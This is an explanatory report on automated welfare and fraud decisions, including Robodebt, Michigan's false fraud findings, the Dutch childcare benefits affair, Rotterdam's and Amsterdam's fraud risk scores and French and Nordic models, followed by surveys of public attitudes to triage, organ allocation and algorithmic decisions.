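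Robodebt billed people for the supposed overpayment, sometimes with an extra charge. Michigan's penalties were far heavier, because state law allowed a fine of four times the overpayment. For someone who had received the maximum benefit of US$362 a week, eight disputed weeks came to US$2,896. The fine added US$11,584, bringing the bill to US$14,480 before interest. The agency could then take the money from the person's wages and tax refunds.

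Lawyers for claimants, including those at a University of Michigan law clinic and the Sugar Law Center in Detroit, noticed the pattern when clients arrived with nearly identical accusations. The Sugar Law Center and others sued in federal court in April 2015, and in August the state stopped issuing fraud findings without human involvement. It then reviewed past cases, first checking about 22,400 automatic findings and concluding that 93% were wrong. The fuller review in 2017 makes it possible to compare findings made by software alone with those that also involved staff.

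| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by software alone | about 40,200 | 85% |
| Made with some staff involvement | about 22,600 | 44% |

Together these come to roughly 44,000 false accusations. The state promised refunds, and the legislature later reduced the penalties, but refunds did not make up for bankruptcies or lost homes. The state argued that Michigan's constitution did not allow people to sue it for damages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that they could, and the state settled that autumn for US$20 million. Had everyone accused shared in it, the settlement would have provided less than half as much per false accusation as Australia's second settlement provides per registered claimant.

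### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays working parents a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. It pays in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and parents must be able to show that they paid the rest of the bill. For years the office ruled that parents who could not document their full contribution had no right to any benefit for that year.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €8,000, and the parents can prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. Their proven costs are €9,500, and 80% of that is €7,600, so a proportionate rule would ask for €400 back. The tax office would have demanded the full €8,000. It also refused affordable repayment plans to parents it labelled deliberately or grossly negligent.

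The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the strict reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law had allowed the office to reclaim a proportionate amount.

From 2013 the office used a *risk classification model*, software that learned from past applications and scored new ones by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Between 2016 and 2018 one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, because the right to the benefit depended on legal residence, not citizenship. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials got no explanation for a high score, so they could not easily see which fact had raised suspicion.

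The case that exposed the affair began with officials' suspicions rather than a score. In 2014 they suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up the families' cases and found that the tax office was withholding documents. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pursued the matter with journalists from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, had advised in 2017 that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see it until 2020.

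A parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election was due. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, went on to lead the next government.

Each parent recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000 and has most of their public debts cancelled. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them, so the minimum payments alone came to over €1.2 billion. Many of these parents were still waiting for a decision on their larger losses. Palmen had by then become the junior minister responsible for redress.

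### Who had to prove what

Normally, someone who claims that another person owes them money has to prove it. Murphy called it "fundamental" that a state should have a proper legal basis for a debt before asserting it against a citizen, especially one with far less money and information than the state. All three systems reversed this burden by treating a missing document or an unanswered letter as enough to establish the debt or offence.

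Robodebt's first letter told recipients that the tax office's figures differed from theirs and asked them to confirm or update their income. If they did not reply, or could not produce enough evidence, the software used the averaged figures. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips at least five years old from employers that might have closed. The department had the power to request these records from employers itself. In 2016 parliament removed the six-year limit on suing for old benefit debts. The Royal Commission wanted the limit restored because other debtors had that protection.

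Failing to answer is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are less likely to answer than people who do not. Someone who has moved house or is too ill to deal with letters will fail to answer whether or not they owe money. Michigan's rule also inferred intent, which fraud requires, from a failure to answer. Its questionnaire asked people whether they had deliberately given false information, but it often went to an online account that they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. The software then treated people who had not seen the question as having meant to deceive.

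Dutch parents usually replied, but officials often did not tell them which document was missing. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. A right of appeal does little when people cannot tell what they need to disprove.

### Money counted, harm left out

None of these systems optimised anything, but each government judged its system by the money it recovered or saved. That measure was flawed because a false debt increases the money a recovery scheme brings in, at least until someone makes the government pay it back, whereas a bad survival forecast reduces the life years a transplant scheme produces.

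Suppose an agency sends 100 people a bill for A$2,000, and only 30 of them owe it. If 80% of each group pay, the agency collects A$160,000 and can report a success. Of that, A$112,000 comes from 56 people who owed nothing. An agency that checked first and billed only the 30 who owed the money would collect A$48,000 and appear to have done much worse.

Agencies in Michigan and the Netherlands had the same financial incentive. The Michigan agency's fund of penalties and interest grew from about US$3 million in 2011 to more than US$150 million in 2016, as false findings added to it. Dutch anti-fraud teams had to recover enough money to justify their own cost. In Australia, the Royal Commission recommended that departments document the assumptions behind expected savings and let the finance ministry test them.

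A fuller calculation would have subtracted the money that people did not owe and counted the fear, debt and illness that the demands caused. Responding to the Royal Commission, Albanese quoted its conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Several families told the courts or the commission that a relative had died by suicide after receiving a debt notice. With these harms included, all three systems would probably have failed by their own standard. Even a favourable result would not have made an unlawful debt lawful.

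### Were the algorithms to blame?

There is a strong case that these were failures of law and administration. A clerk could have done Robodebt's division on paper, and it would have been just as unlawful. Government lawyers had identified the problem before anyone built the system, and officials hid it from the people who might have stopped them. Of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, only two are mainly about automated decisions and two about matching data between agencies. Most of the others concern other matters, including legal advice, Cabinet papers, the Ombudsman and the treatment of claimants. In the Netherlands, the all-or-nothing rule ruined families whether a model, an official or a tip-off had picked them out, and judges upheld it for years.

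Michigan's figures partly support this argument. Findings with some staff involvement were still wrong 44% of the time, so involving a person did not make up for a bad rule. But findings made by the software alone were wrong about twice as often. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, though the gap is large enough to suggest that staff caught some mistakes.

Automation also removed an unintended limit on the harm a bad rule could do, which was the staff time each case required. When Australian staff checked discrepancies themselves, the department pursued about 20,000 a year. By late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week. At the old pace, the four and a half years of Robodebt would have produced around 90,000 cases, so even if every one had been wrong, the total would have been about a fifth of the 433,000 unlawful debts.

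The Dutch model also used nationality to decide whom to investigate. This would have been discriminatory even if the repayment rule had been fair, and parents had no way to discover that their nationality had counted against them. The problem of automated decisions is unresolved in Australia too. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, welcomed the findings against the two officials but argued that the government still needed stronger regulation of its automated decisions.

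## Can a fraud risk score be made fair enough to be accepted?

Amsterdam spent four years trying to build a fair fraud risk score, and gave up in November 2023 because it could not show that the score was free of discrimination. Unlike Robodebt, a fraud score can be lawful and work as intended, yet still lead investigators mostly to people who have done nothing wrong.

### How a score learns whom to suspect

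To build a risk score, an agency collects the files of people it has already investigated. Each file contains facts about the person and a label for whether investigators found a problem. Software works out which combinations of facts tend to go with a recorded problem and uses them to score people nobody has investigated. Investigators start with the highest scores.

Rotterdam used a fraud risk score between 2017 and 2021 to choose about 1,000 of its 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation each year. The city trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to an article on the website of the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and analysed it. It consists of 500 decision trees, each of which applies up to nine tests, such as whether the person is a woman, to arrive at a value. Each tree corrects for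 the errors of the earlier ones, and the model combines all 500 values into a score between 0 and 1. The label it was trained to predict covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud.

### Why most people flagged may be innocent

Suppose an agency pays 10,000 people, and 300 of them (3%) are getting money they aren't entitled to. It can afford 1,000 investigations.

| | Using the score | Choosing at random |
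|---|---|---|
| Wrongly paid people found | 150 | 30 |
| Wrongly paid people missed | 150 | 270 |
| Correctly paid people investigated | 850 | 970 |

The score finds five times as many wrong payments as random checks, yet 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A better model would help, but there are only 300 wrong payments to find, so even with a perfect score, investigators would check 700 correctly paid people if the agency still required 1,000 investigations.

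Rotterdam's score was much weaker than this one. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than picking people at random. About 21% of the people the city picked at random had broken a rule, so 1,000 investigations based on the score would have found roughly 315 problems instead of 210. The other 685 people would have been investigated despite having broken no rule. One recipient, whom the Pulitzer Center's article calls Imane, had her benefits suspended for two days over the wrong bank statements and said it took her two years to recover.

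### Why a score cannot be fair in every way

Suppose the 10,000 people are split into two groups of 5,000, with 100 people wrongly paid in group A and 200 in group B. The score still finds half the wrong payments in each group, 50 in A and 100 in B. The agency can set up the score so that either a flag is equally reliable for both groups or correctly paid people run the same risk of being flagged in both.

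| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Flags equally reliable** | | |
| People flagged | 333 | 667 |
| Flags that are right | 15% | 15% |
| Correctly paid people who are flagged | 5.8% | 11.8% |
| **Correctly paid people at equal risk** | | |
| People flagged | 479 | 521 |
| Flags that are right | 10.4% | 19.2% |
| Correctly paid people who are flagged | 8.8% | 8.8% |

With equally reliable flags, a correctly paid person in group B is twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group A. With equal risk, the agency investigates people in group A on much weaker evidence. The conflict follows from the definitions:

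F = C × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

*F* is the share of correctly paid people whom the score flags (the false positive rate), *C* is the share of wrong payments it catches, *p* is the share of the group that is wrongly paid (the base rate), and *v* is the share of flags that are right (the precision). If *p* differs between two groups, then *F*, *C* and *v* cannot all be equal unless the score flags no one wrongly. The agency could equalise *F* and *v*, but it would then catch about half as large a share of the wrong payments in group B as in group A.

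The base rates may be wrong, because agencies estimate them from past investigations. Suppose men and women make mistakes at the same rate, but the agency found most of the women in its files through tip-offs, which uncover a mistake 40% of the time, and most of the men through sweeps of whole neighbourhoods, which uncover one 20% of the time. A model trained on these files will score women as twice as risky. It will then flag more women, and their files will go into next year's training data. Rotterdam mixed tip-offs, themed investigations and random checks in its training data, but Lighthouse Reports could not establish which groups this had affected.

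### SyRI and the problem of secrecy

In 2020, Dutch judges considered whether the state could keep a risk model secret. The model was part of the System Risk Indication, or SyRI, which let public bodies pool their records about people and search them for signs of benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law listed 17 categories of data, so broad that the court could hardly think of any personal data they left out. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. If someone's total passed a threshold, analysts checked the case and could file a risk report, which the state could keep for two years without telling the person. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

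Civil liberties groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life because nobody outside the government could check what the system was doing. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify linking the data, did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked, and held that risk profiles do not in themselves violate that right.

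The state had refused to disclose the model in case people changed their behaviour to avoid it. The judges therefore could not verify the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, or tell whether the warning signs were valid. They also could not rule out that the model was treating poverty or an immigrant background as suspicious. The analysts' checks did not solve this, because the final selection was secret too. The court also objected that no independent body reviewed each project before it began.

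The worry about evasion is reasonable for signs people can hide, such as money moved between accounts, but it does not justify secrecy about the use of age or address. The ruling left open whether a score would be acceptable if outsiders could inspect it, and Rotterdam and Amsterdam both let outsiders inspect theirs.

### What Rotterdam's model reacted to

Lighthouse Reports tested the 315 inputs to Rotterdam's fraud risk score by making copies of the training data and changing one fact for everybody. In one copy everyone was a man and in another everyone was a woman, so any difference in the scores came from gender alone. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. The differences added up when the journalists combined several traits, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely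 to be in the group as a single Dutch man.

Age affected the score most, and young people scored highest. But only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880, so young people's scores were based on very little data. Caseworkers' opinions also affected the score. The Pulitzer Center describes a file in which a caseworker had noted that a woman's clothing, make-up or hairstyle was unsuitable for a job application.

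These tests show which facts raised a person's score. They can't show whether the higher scores were mistaken, because Rotterdam withheld the results of the investigations, and Lighthouse Reports acknowledged that some groups might really break the rules more often. The city had stopped using the score in 2021, after finding similar biases itself and changing the inputs four times. It told the journalists that such a model could never be entirely free of bias.

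### Amsterdam follows the advice

Amsterdam began work on its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, and avoided most of Rotterdam's mistakes. At the time, a caseworker read each welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home without warning. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was to take over the first reading. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real problems, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

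The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which is designed to show how much each fact adds to the score. It used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It commissioned a human rights assessment, and its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Smart Check made no final decisions. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* page in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checks each flag, another investigates and a third decides.

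The weakness was in the training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. The model learned to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, though caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city gave its test results for the first version to Lighthouse Reports, which calculated four measures of fairness.

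| Share of people | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows that flags on Dutch applicants are less reliable. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that mistaken investigations would fall evenly on both groups. This is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't protect innocent applicants equally. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each whole group, it would have flagged 28% of the innocent Dutch applicants and 37% of the innocent non-Dutch ones.

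### The bias that changed direction

The city ran the first version on a year of recent applications and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. It then tried to remove the bias against migrants by *reweighting* the training data, or counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose investigators had found problems with 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. Each of the 40 would count 1.25 times and each of the 60 would count 0.83 times, so that both groups appeared to have 50 problem cases. The cases without problems would count 0.83 times each for Western applicants and 1.25 times each for non-Western ones.

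Reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the test data, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In spring and summer 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications.

| Who made the selection | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, on past applications | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by 30%), people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often) |
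| Reweighted model, on live applications | Women (by 22%), Dutch nationals |

The live results were biased in the same direction as the caseworkers the model was meant to improve on. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting had widened the difference. The city had not checked for this gap.

The pilot also flagged more people than before, and its flags were hardly more reliable than the caseworkers'. Lighthouse Reports blames the increase on a threshold that suited training data full of problem cases and that the city could easily have raised. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance contradict each other, and Lighthouse Reports'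 is more convincing because it had the city's own counts.

The city's use of "inconclusive" is easier to defend for the bias. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and 98 women (12.2%), a rate 22% higher for women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. If the model wrongly flagged more people with the same 22% difference, chance would be a less likely explanation. Either way, a short pilot could not provide the proof of fairness that the city had asked for.

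### Objections that better data could not meet

In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had asked the city to stop the project. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights. The city removed age and some other inputs in response but continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. But the base-rate example above, which also uses 3%, shows why a rate that low makes a large number of false positives hard to avoid.

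Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in particular areas, worse off, and that nobody could test every combination. He also doubted that a state should use data on other people's past behaviour to judge a citizen at all. Elected councillors had little chance to debate these issues before the launch because they learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

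Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot that November, although De Koning had wanted another year of testing. The council endorsed the decision the following April. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found their selections biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council's members had always called the old system discriminatory too. The city promised a report on caseworkers' bias, but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

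### France, Sweden and Denmark

France still uses its score, which Cnaf, the national family benefits agency, calculates every month for more than 13 million households. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to ban the algorithm, and ten more had joined them by January 2026. They argue that it discriminates against poor and disabled people, because a low income, unemployment and receiving minimum income or disability benefits all raise a person's score. La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case, reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the French ombudsman supported the claim of discrimination in an opinion to the court.

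Cnaf replaced the model in January 2026 and published the new one's source code for the first time. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the model looks for households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. It leaves out nationality, gender, address, previous checks and how often people contact the agency, but keeps income and the amount of benefit received, because Cnaf considers it unavoidable to use a claimant's economic situation. The agency adds that a person makes the final decision to investigate, and that the score selected only 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks its staff carried out in 2024, which is about 160,000 checks.

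The claimants do not accept that the new model solves the problem. La Quadrature du Net says an internal Cnaf study acknowledged discriminatory effects, and it argued in a February 2026 filing that the study covered both the old model and the new one. The group expected a public hearing that spring. Cnaf was still using the new model in April.

Publishing the code answers the objection that defeated SyRI, but it also makes the remaining disagreement clearer. Benefits for people with low or irregular earnings depend on frequent income reports, which allow more mistakes. An accurate forecast of overpayments would therefore flag these people more often, even with more accurate data.

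In Sweden, the social insurance agency gave fraud risk scores to parents who claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. A government inspectorate concluded in 2018 that the score did not treat people equally, and the insurance agency called the analysis flawed. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported in November 2024 that the score disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees.

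That month Amnesty International criticised Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, for using dozens of fraud models. One searched for unusual living arrangements among people claiming as single, and another for ties to countries outside Europe's single market. The agency denied that this was the kind of social scoring that the EU's AI Act bans. NNIT, a company that builds some of the algorithms, cited confidentiality and refused to describe its contracts, according to the researchers' account for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Outsiders can test the French claims against published code, but Denmark and Sweden did not make that possible.

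### Random checks and human choice

Random checks give everyone the same chance of being investigated, whatever their income or nationality. In the example with two groups, randomly checking 10% of people would mean investigating 10% of the correctly paid people in each group. Investigators would find problems with 2% of the people they checked in group A and 4% in group B, so random checks fail the test of equal reliability. Few people would call random checks biased for that reason, which suggests that equal reliability isn't what most people mean by fairness here.

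How a lottery compares with a score depends on whether the agency holds constant the number of investigations or the number of wrong payments found. With 1,000 investigations, random checks would bother 970 correctly paid people instead of 850, and would find 120 fewer wrong payments. To find the same 150 wrong payments as the score, the agency would have to carry out 5,000 investigations and bother 4,850 correctly paid people. A lottery is therefore a good replacement for a weak score like Rotterdam's, but replacing a strong score with one means missing many more wrong payments or investigating many more people. Agencies need some random checks in any case, because only random checks show how common mistakes are without the bias of earlier selections. An ethics working group at Cnaf noted in November 2025 that the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks, because the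 Council of Europe had been urging governments to abandon targeting models since 2017.

The case for letting caseworkers choose which claimants to check is weaker. Caseworkers can notice facts that a form leaves out, but Amsterdam's were biased, and the city measured their biases only because it was building a model to compare with them. Human selection can also be hard to challenge. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net went to court over agreements under which French police and benefit offices exchange information, after revealing that the offices had checked claimants at the request of the police.

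Agencies can also reduce the harm of a false positive. A request for one document is easier to accept than an unannounced home visit, regardless of how the agency chose the person. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home. This treated them equally but was far more intrusive than any score.

Pre-filled forms can also reduce the number of mistakes. Since March 2025 France has filled in the quarterly income forms of 6.4 million benefit recipients with figures from employers and other agencies, and a year later recipients were approving 96% of the forms unchanged, according to Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026). Thomas Desmoulins, who runs the agency's checks, expects the checks to recover less money in 2026 and 2027 as a result, and calls that a good thing.

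## Do people object to the total, the machine or the process?

In the real cases, people encountered a rule's aim, its mechanical application and the way officials introduced it all at once, so the protests alone don't show which of these they objected to. Surveys and experiments can vary these one at a time. They suggest that most people accept the aim of saving the most lives in a pandemic, but are less sure about it for organ transplants. People tend to prefer a human decision-maker, though sometimes only slightly. There is less evidence on process. Giving reasons seems to help, but in one large experiment, telling people that they could appeal made no clear difference.

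### Two patients and one ventilator

In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, Keßler and Krumpal (2025) asked 1,998 people in Europe and North America to imagine advising a hospital with one ventilator and two patients who would almost certainly die without it. A computer chose each fact about the patients randomly and independently, so the researchers could calculate how much each one changed a patient's chance of getting the ventilator.

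| Fact about the patient | Change in the chance of getting the ventilator |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of survival instead of 20% | +29.9 points |
| Aged 75 instead of 25 | −28.3 points |
| Has children | +9.4 points |
| Vaccinated | +7.7 points |
| Does volunteer work | +3.8 points |
| Overweight | −3 points |
| Has a disability | −1 point (not statistically significant) |
| Already on a ventilator | No effect |

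If these effects add up, people would give almost equal priority to a 25-year-old with a 20% chance of survival and a 75-year-old with an 80% chance. If saving them would give the younger patient another 57 years and the older one another 12, their expected gains are also close, at 0.2 × 57 = 11.4 years and 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 years. A rule that counted only lives would give the older patient much higher priority. On average, then, people chose roughly as if they were adding up life years.

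The match may be partly a coincidence. Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020), in *Which factors should be included in triage?*, asked 763 people in the UK to choose between pairs of patients who differed in only one respect. When there was a clear difference in age, 71% to 79% chose the younger patient, although both had the same chance of survival and the same number of years left. A rule that adds up life years would give these two patients equal priority, so people seem to favour the young for other reasons as well. Their other answers mostly fit such a rule. When the difference was clear, 72% to 93% chose the patient more likely to survive, and 88% to 94% chose the one who needed less time on the ventilator, which would free it for others.

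Many people preferred chance when patients differed only slightly. About half chose a coin toss between patients with a 51% and a 49% chance of survival, and 65% did so between patients aged 72 and 71. But lotteries are unpopular as a general allocation rule. When Keßler and Krumpal asked people to rate the fairness of eight rules from 1 to 6, drawing lots came last with an average of 2.4. New York's ventilator guidelines fall between a tie-breaker and a general lottery, since they call for drawing lots among patients with the same triage colour, whose chances of survival can differ a good deal.

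The largest experiment on lotteries, reported in *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries, most of them in the winter of 2020–21. Everyone read about a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. A random half read that the clinic drew names, and the rest read that a committee of independent doctors picked the nurses who would benefit most. Average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee, and the committee scored higher in every country. Support for the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India.

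No participant saw both versions, so people weren't reacting to the contrast between them. But the committee version differs from the lottery in two ways. It uses human judgment instead of chance, and it aims for the greatest benefit instead of equal odds. The result is therefore good evidence that people dislike lotteries, but weaker evidence that they favor maximizing total benefit. Averages may also hide disagreement. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier research in which some large groups wanted extensive triage and others wanted none.

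### Benefit, need and blame

People also endorse rules that conflict. Keßler and Krumpal found that giving priority to the patients most likely to survive had the highest fairness rating, 5.0 out of 6, but treating the sickest first scored 4.2, even though the sickest patients often have the worst chances. *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Buckwalter and Peterson, 2020) reports three experiments in which 1,868 Americans likewise supported both helping the worst-off and producing the most benefit when resources were first handed out. Wilkinson and colleagues suspect that some people assume the sickest patients benefit most.

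Another possibility is that people care about the gain from treatment, which depends on both. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, asked 505 people in the UK whether each of 30 features should count for or against a patient. A chance of dying soon was among the three that counted most in a patient's favour, and a low chance of survival was among the three that counted most against. Together, these answers resemble the subtraction behind the British liver score. But the other four top features were pregnancy, a long wait, a history of violent crime and needlessly risking infection, and no survival formula includes the last two.

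Public opinion can also favour what the law forbids. In the British survey by Wilkinson and colleagues, 74% chose a patient without a disability over one with a profound learning disability. In the experiment by Keßler and Krumpal, disability hardly mattered. That experiment mentioned an unspecified disability among several other facts, while the survey described a severe one and made it the only difference between the patients. When nothing else separates two patients, a mild preference is enough to decide the choice. Disability organisations had good reason in 2020 to rely on anti-discrimination law as well as public sympathy.

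Most respondents also accepted taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. In the British survey, 86% would do so when the new patient's chance of survival was far better, slightly fewer than would have chosen that patient if neither had started treatment. Wilkinson and colleagues add that people at public meetings in Maryland and Texas had more doubts, though 62% accepted it in some circumstances. The German doctors who challenged their parliament's ban on such withdrawals may therefore have been closer to public opinion than the parliament, although neither survey focused on Germany.

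These surveys present each patient's chance of survival as a fact. A triage officer has only an uncertain score, so a person can consistently support saving the most lives and oppose a protocol that predicts survival badly. According to *Race and resource allocation*, most American and British respondents gave ventilators to the patients more likely to survive, whatever their race. This result supports the aim of the triage rules, but part of the American dispute was about whether SOFA correctly estimated Black patients' chances of survival.

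### Are organs different?

Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, asked 1,267 people in Switzerland, including doctors and medical students, how to share 100 donated kidneys among 500 patients. Among lay people, the most popular rules were treating the most urgent cases first, which 83.8% called fair, and using a waiting list, which 69.5% called fair. Among general practitioners, the most popular rule was giving kidneys to the people who would live longest because of the transplant, which 79.7% called fair. This rule is close to the life-years formula that American patients opposed in Dallas in 2007.

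The resource doesn't fully explain the difference from the Covid-19 surveys, because lay people gave Krütli and colleagues much the same answers about hospital beds in a flu epidemic. The form of the question may matter more. Choosing between an 80% and a 20% chance of survival shows people a trade-off that they don't see when they rate a principle such as "sickest first". Answers about age follow a similar pattern. *Who Shall Not Be Treated*, an analysis of survey data from 28 nations, found that majorities in most countries rejected age as a criterion for health care priorities. Yet most people in the British survey chose the younger patient when they had to pick one.

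*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (Bunnik, 2023) reviews the research and concludes that the public has no single preference. An Australian survey found the same split between the public and professionals as the Swiss one, but in a German interview study patients gave priority to people who would live longer and better after a transplant. The public more consistently wants to count it against patients if they caused their own illness. Bunnik argues that policymakers should not follow the public on this, partly because addiction is an illness largely outside a patient's control. British patients who complained that the liver score passed over young people born with their disease held a milder version of the public's view.

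*Israeli Medical Experts' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs* describes earlier research in which people felt little ambivalence about using time on the waiting list to allocate organs, because this criterion is objective and works almost automatically. At least for a queue, the lack of human judgment seems to be part of the appeal.

### A person or a program?

When asked directly whether a human or an algorithm should decide, most people choose the human. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, typically involving serious risks, and a strong majority in every country preferred a human.

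Even a large majority can prefer human decision-makers only weakly. In their 2025 study *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan measured preferences about who should decide benefit claims on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). When told that both would be equally fast and accurate, British respondents gave an average answer of 45.4, slightly on the human side of the midpoint, though individual answers varied widely.

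The researchers then made the program faster but less accurate. In a US sample of 987 people, where public servants took eight weeks, each week saved made up for 2.4 percentage points of extra wrongful rejections. In a UK sample of 1,462, where the wait was four weeks, each week saved made up for 5 points. Because a week is twice as large a share of the British wait, both results come to about 0.2 points of extra errors for each 1% cut in waiting time. In a third experiment, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, and the rate was again about 0.2. People seem willing to accept more machine errors in return for a shorter wait, and the rate at which they make that trade is fairly stable.

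In both countries, current claimants were nearly 6 points less favourable to the AI program than other people, averaged over all the combinations of speed and accuracy. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the United States and by 4.2 in the UK, where the researchers paid for accurate guesses. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that having claimed benefits in the past, or knowing a claimant, improved the guesses. A government that tested a new system on a typical cross-section of the public would therefore mostly hear from people who would never face its decisions and who overestimate how willing claimants are to accept it.

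The type of task matters too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2018 American experiment in which people rated human and algorithmic decisions about equally fair for mechanical work such as scheduling. For hiring and evaluating staff, they rated the algorithm less fair, partly because they thought it lacked intuition. Scoring a patient for a transplant resembles both kinds of task, because the arithmetic is mechanical but the result can look like a judgment of the person.

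Some laboratory studies have instead found a preference for algorithms. In an experiment on redistributing money, more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a human decision-maker. They later judged the two equally fair but were less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions. Their ratings depended mainly on their own financial interest and their ideas of fairness. In a game that punished rule-breaking, participants thought human and automated penalties were about equally fair, except that they gave a human credit for choosing a lighter penalty. This suggests that one reason to prefer a human is the hope of mercy.

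### The liver survey

The British study *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) is the closest to the real cases. It surveyed 172 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and 69.2% found using AI to allocate livers acceptable, compared with 84.3% for AI in medicine generally.

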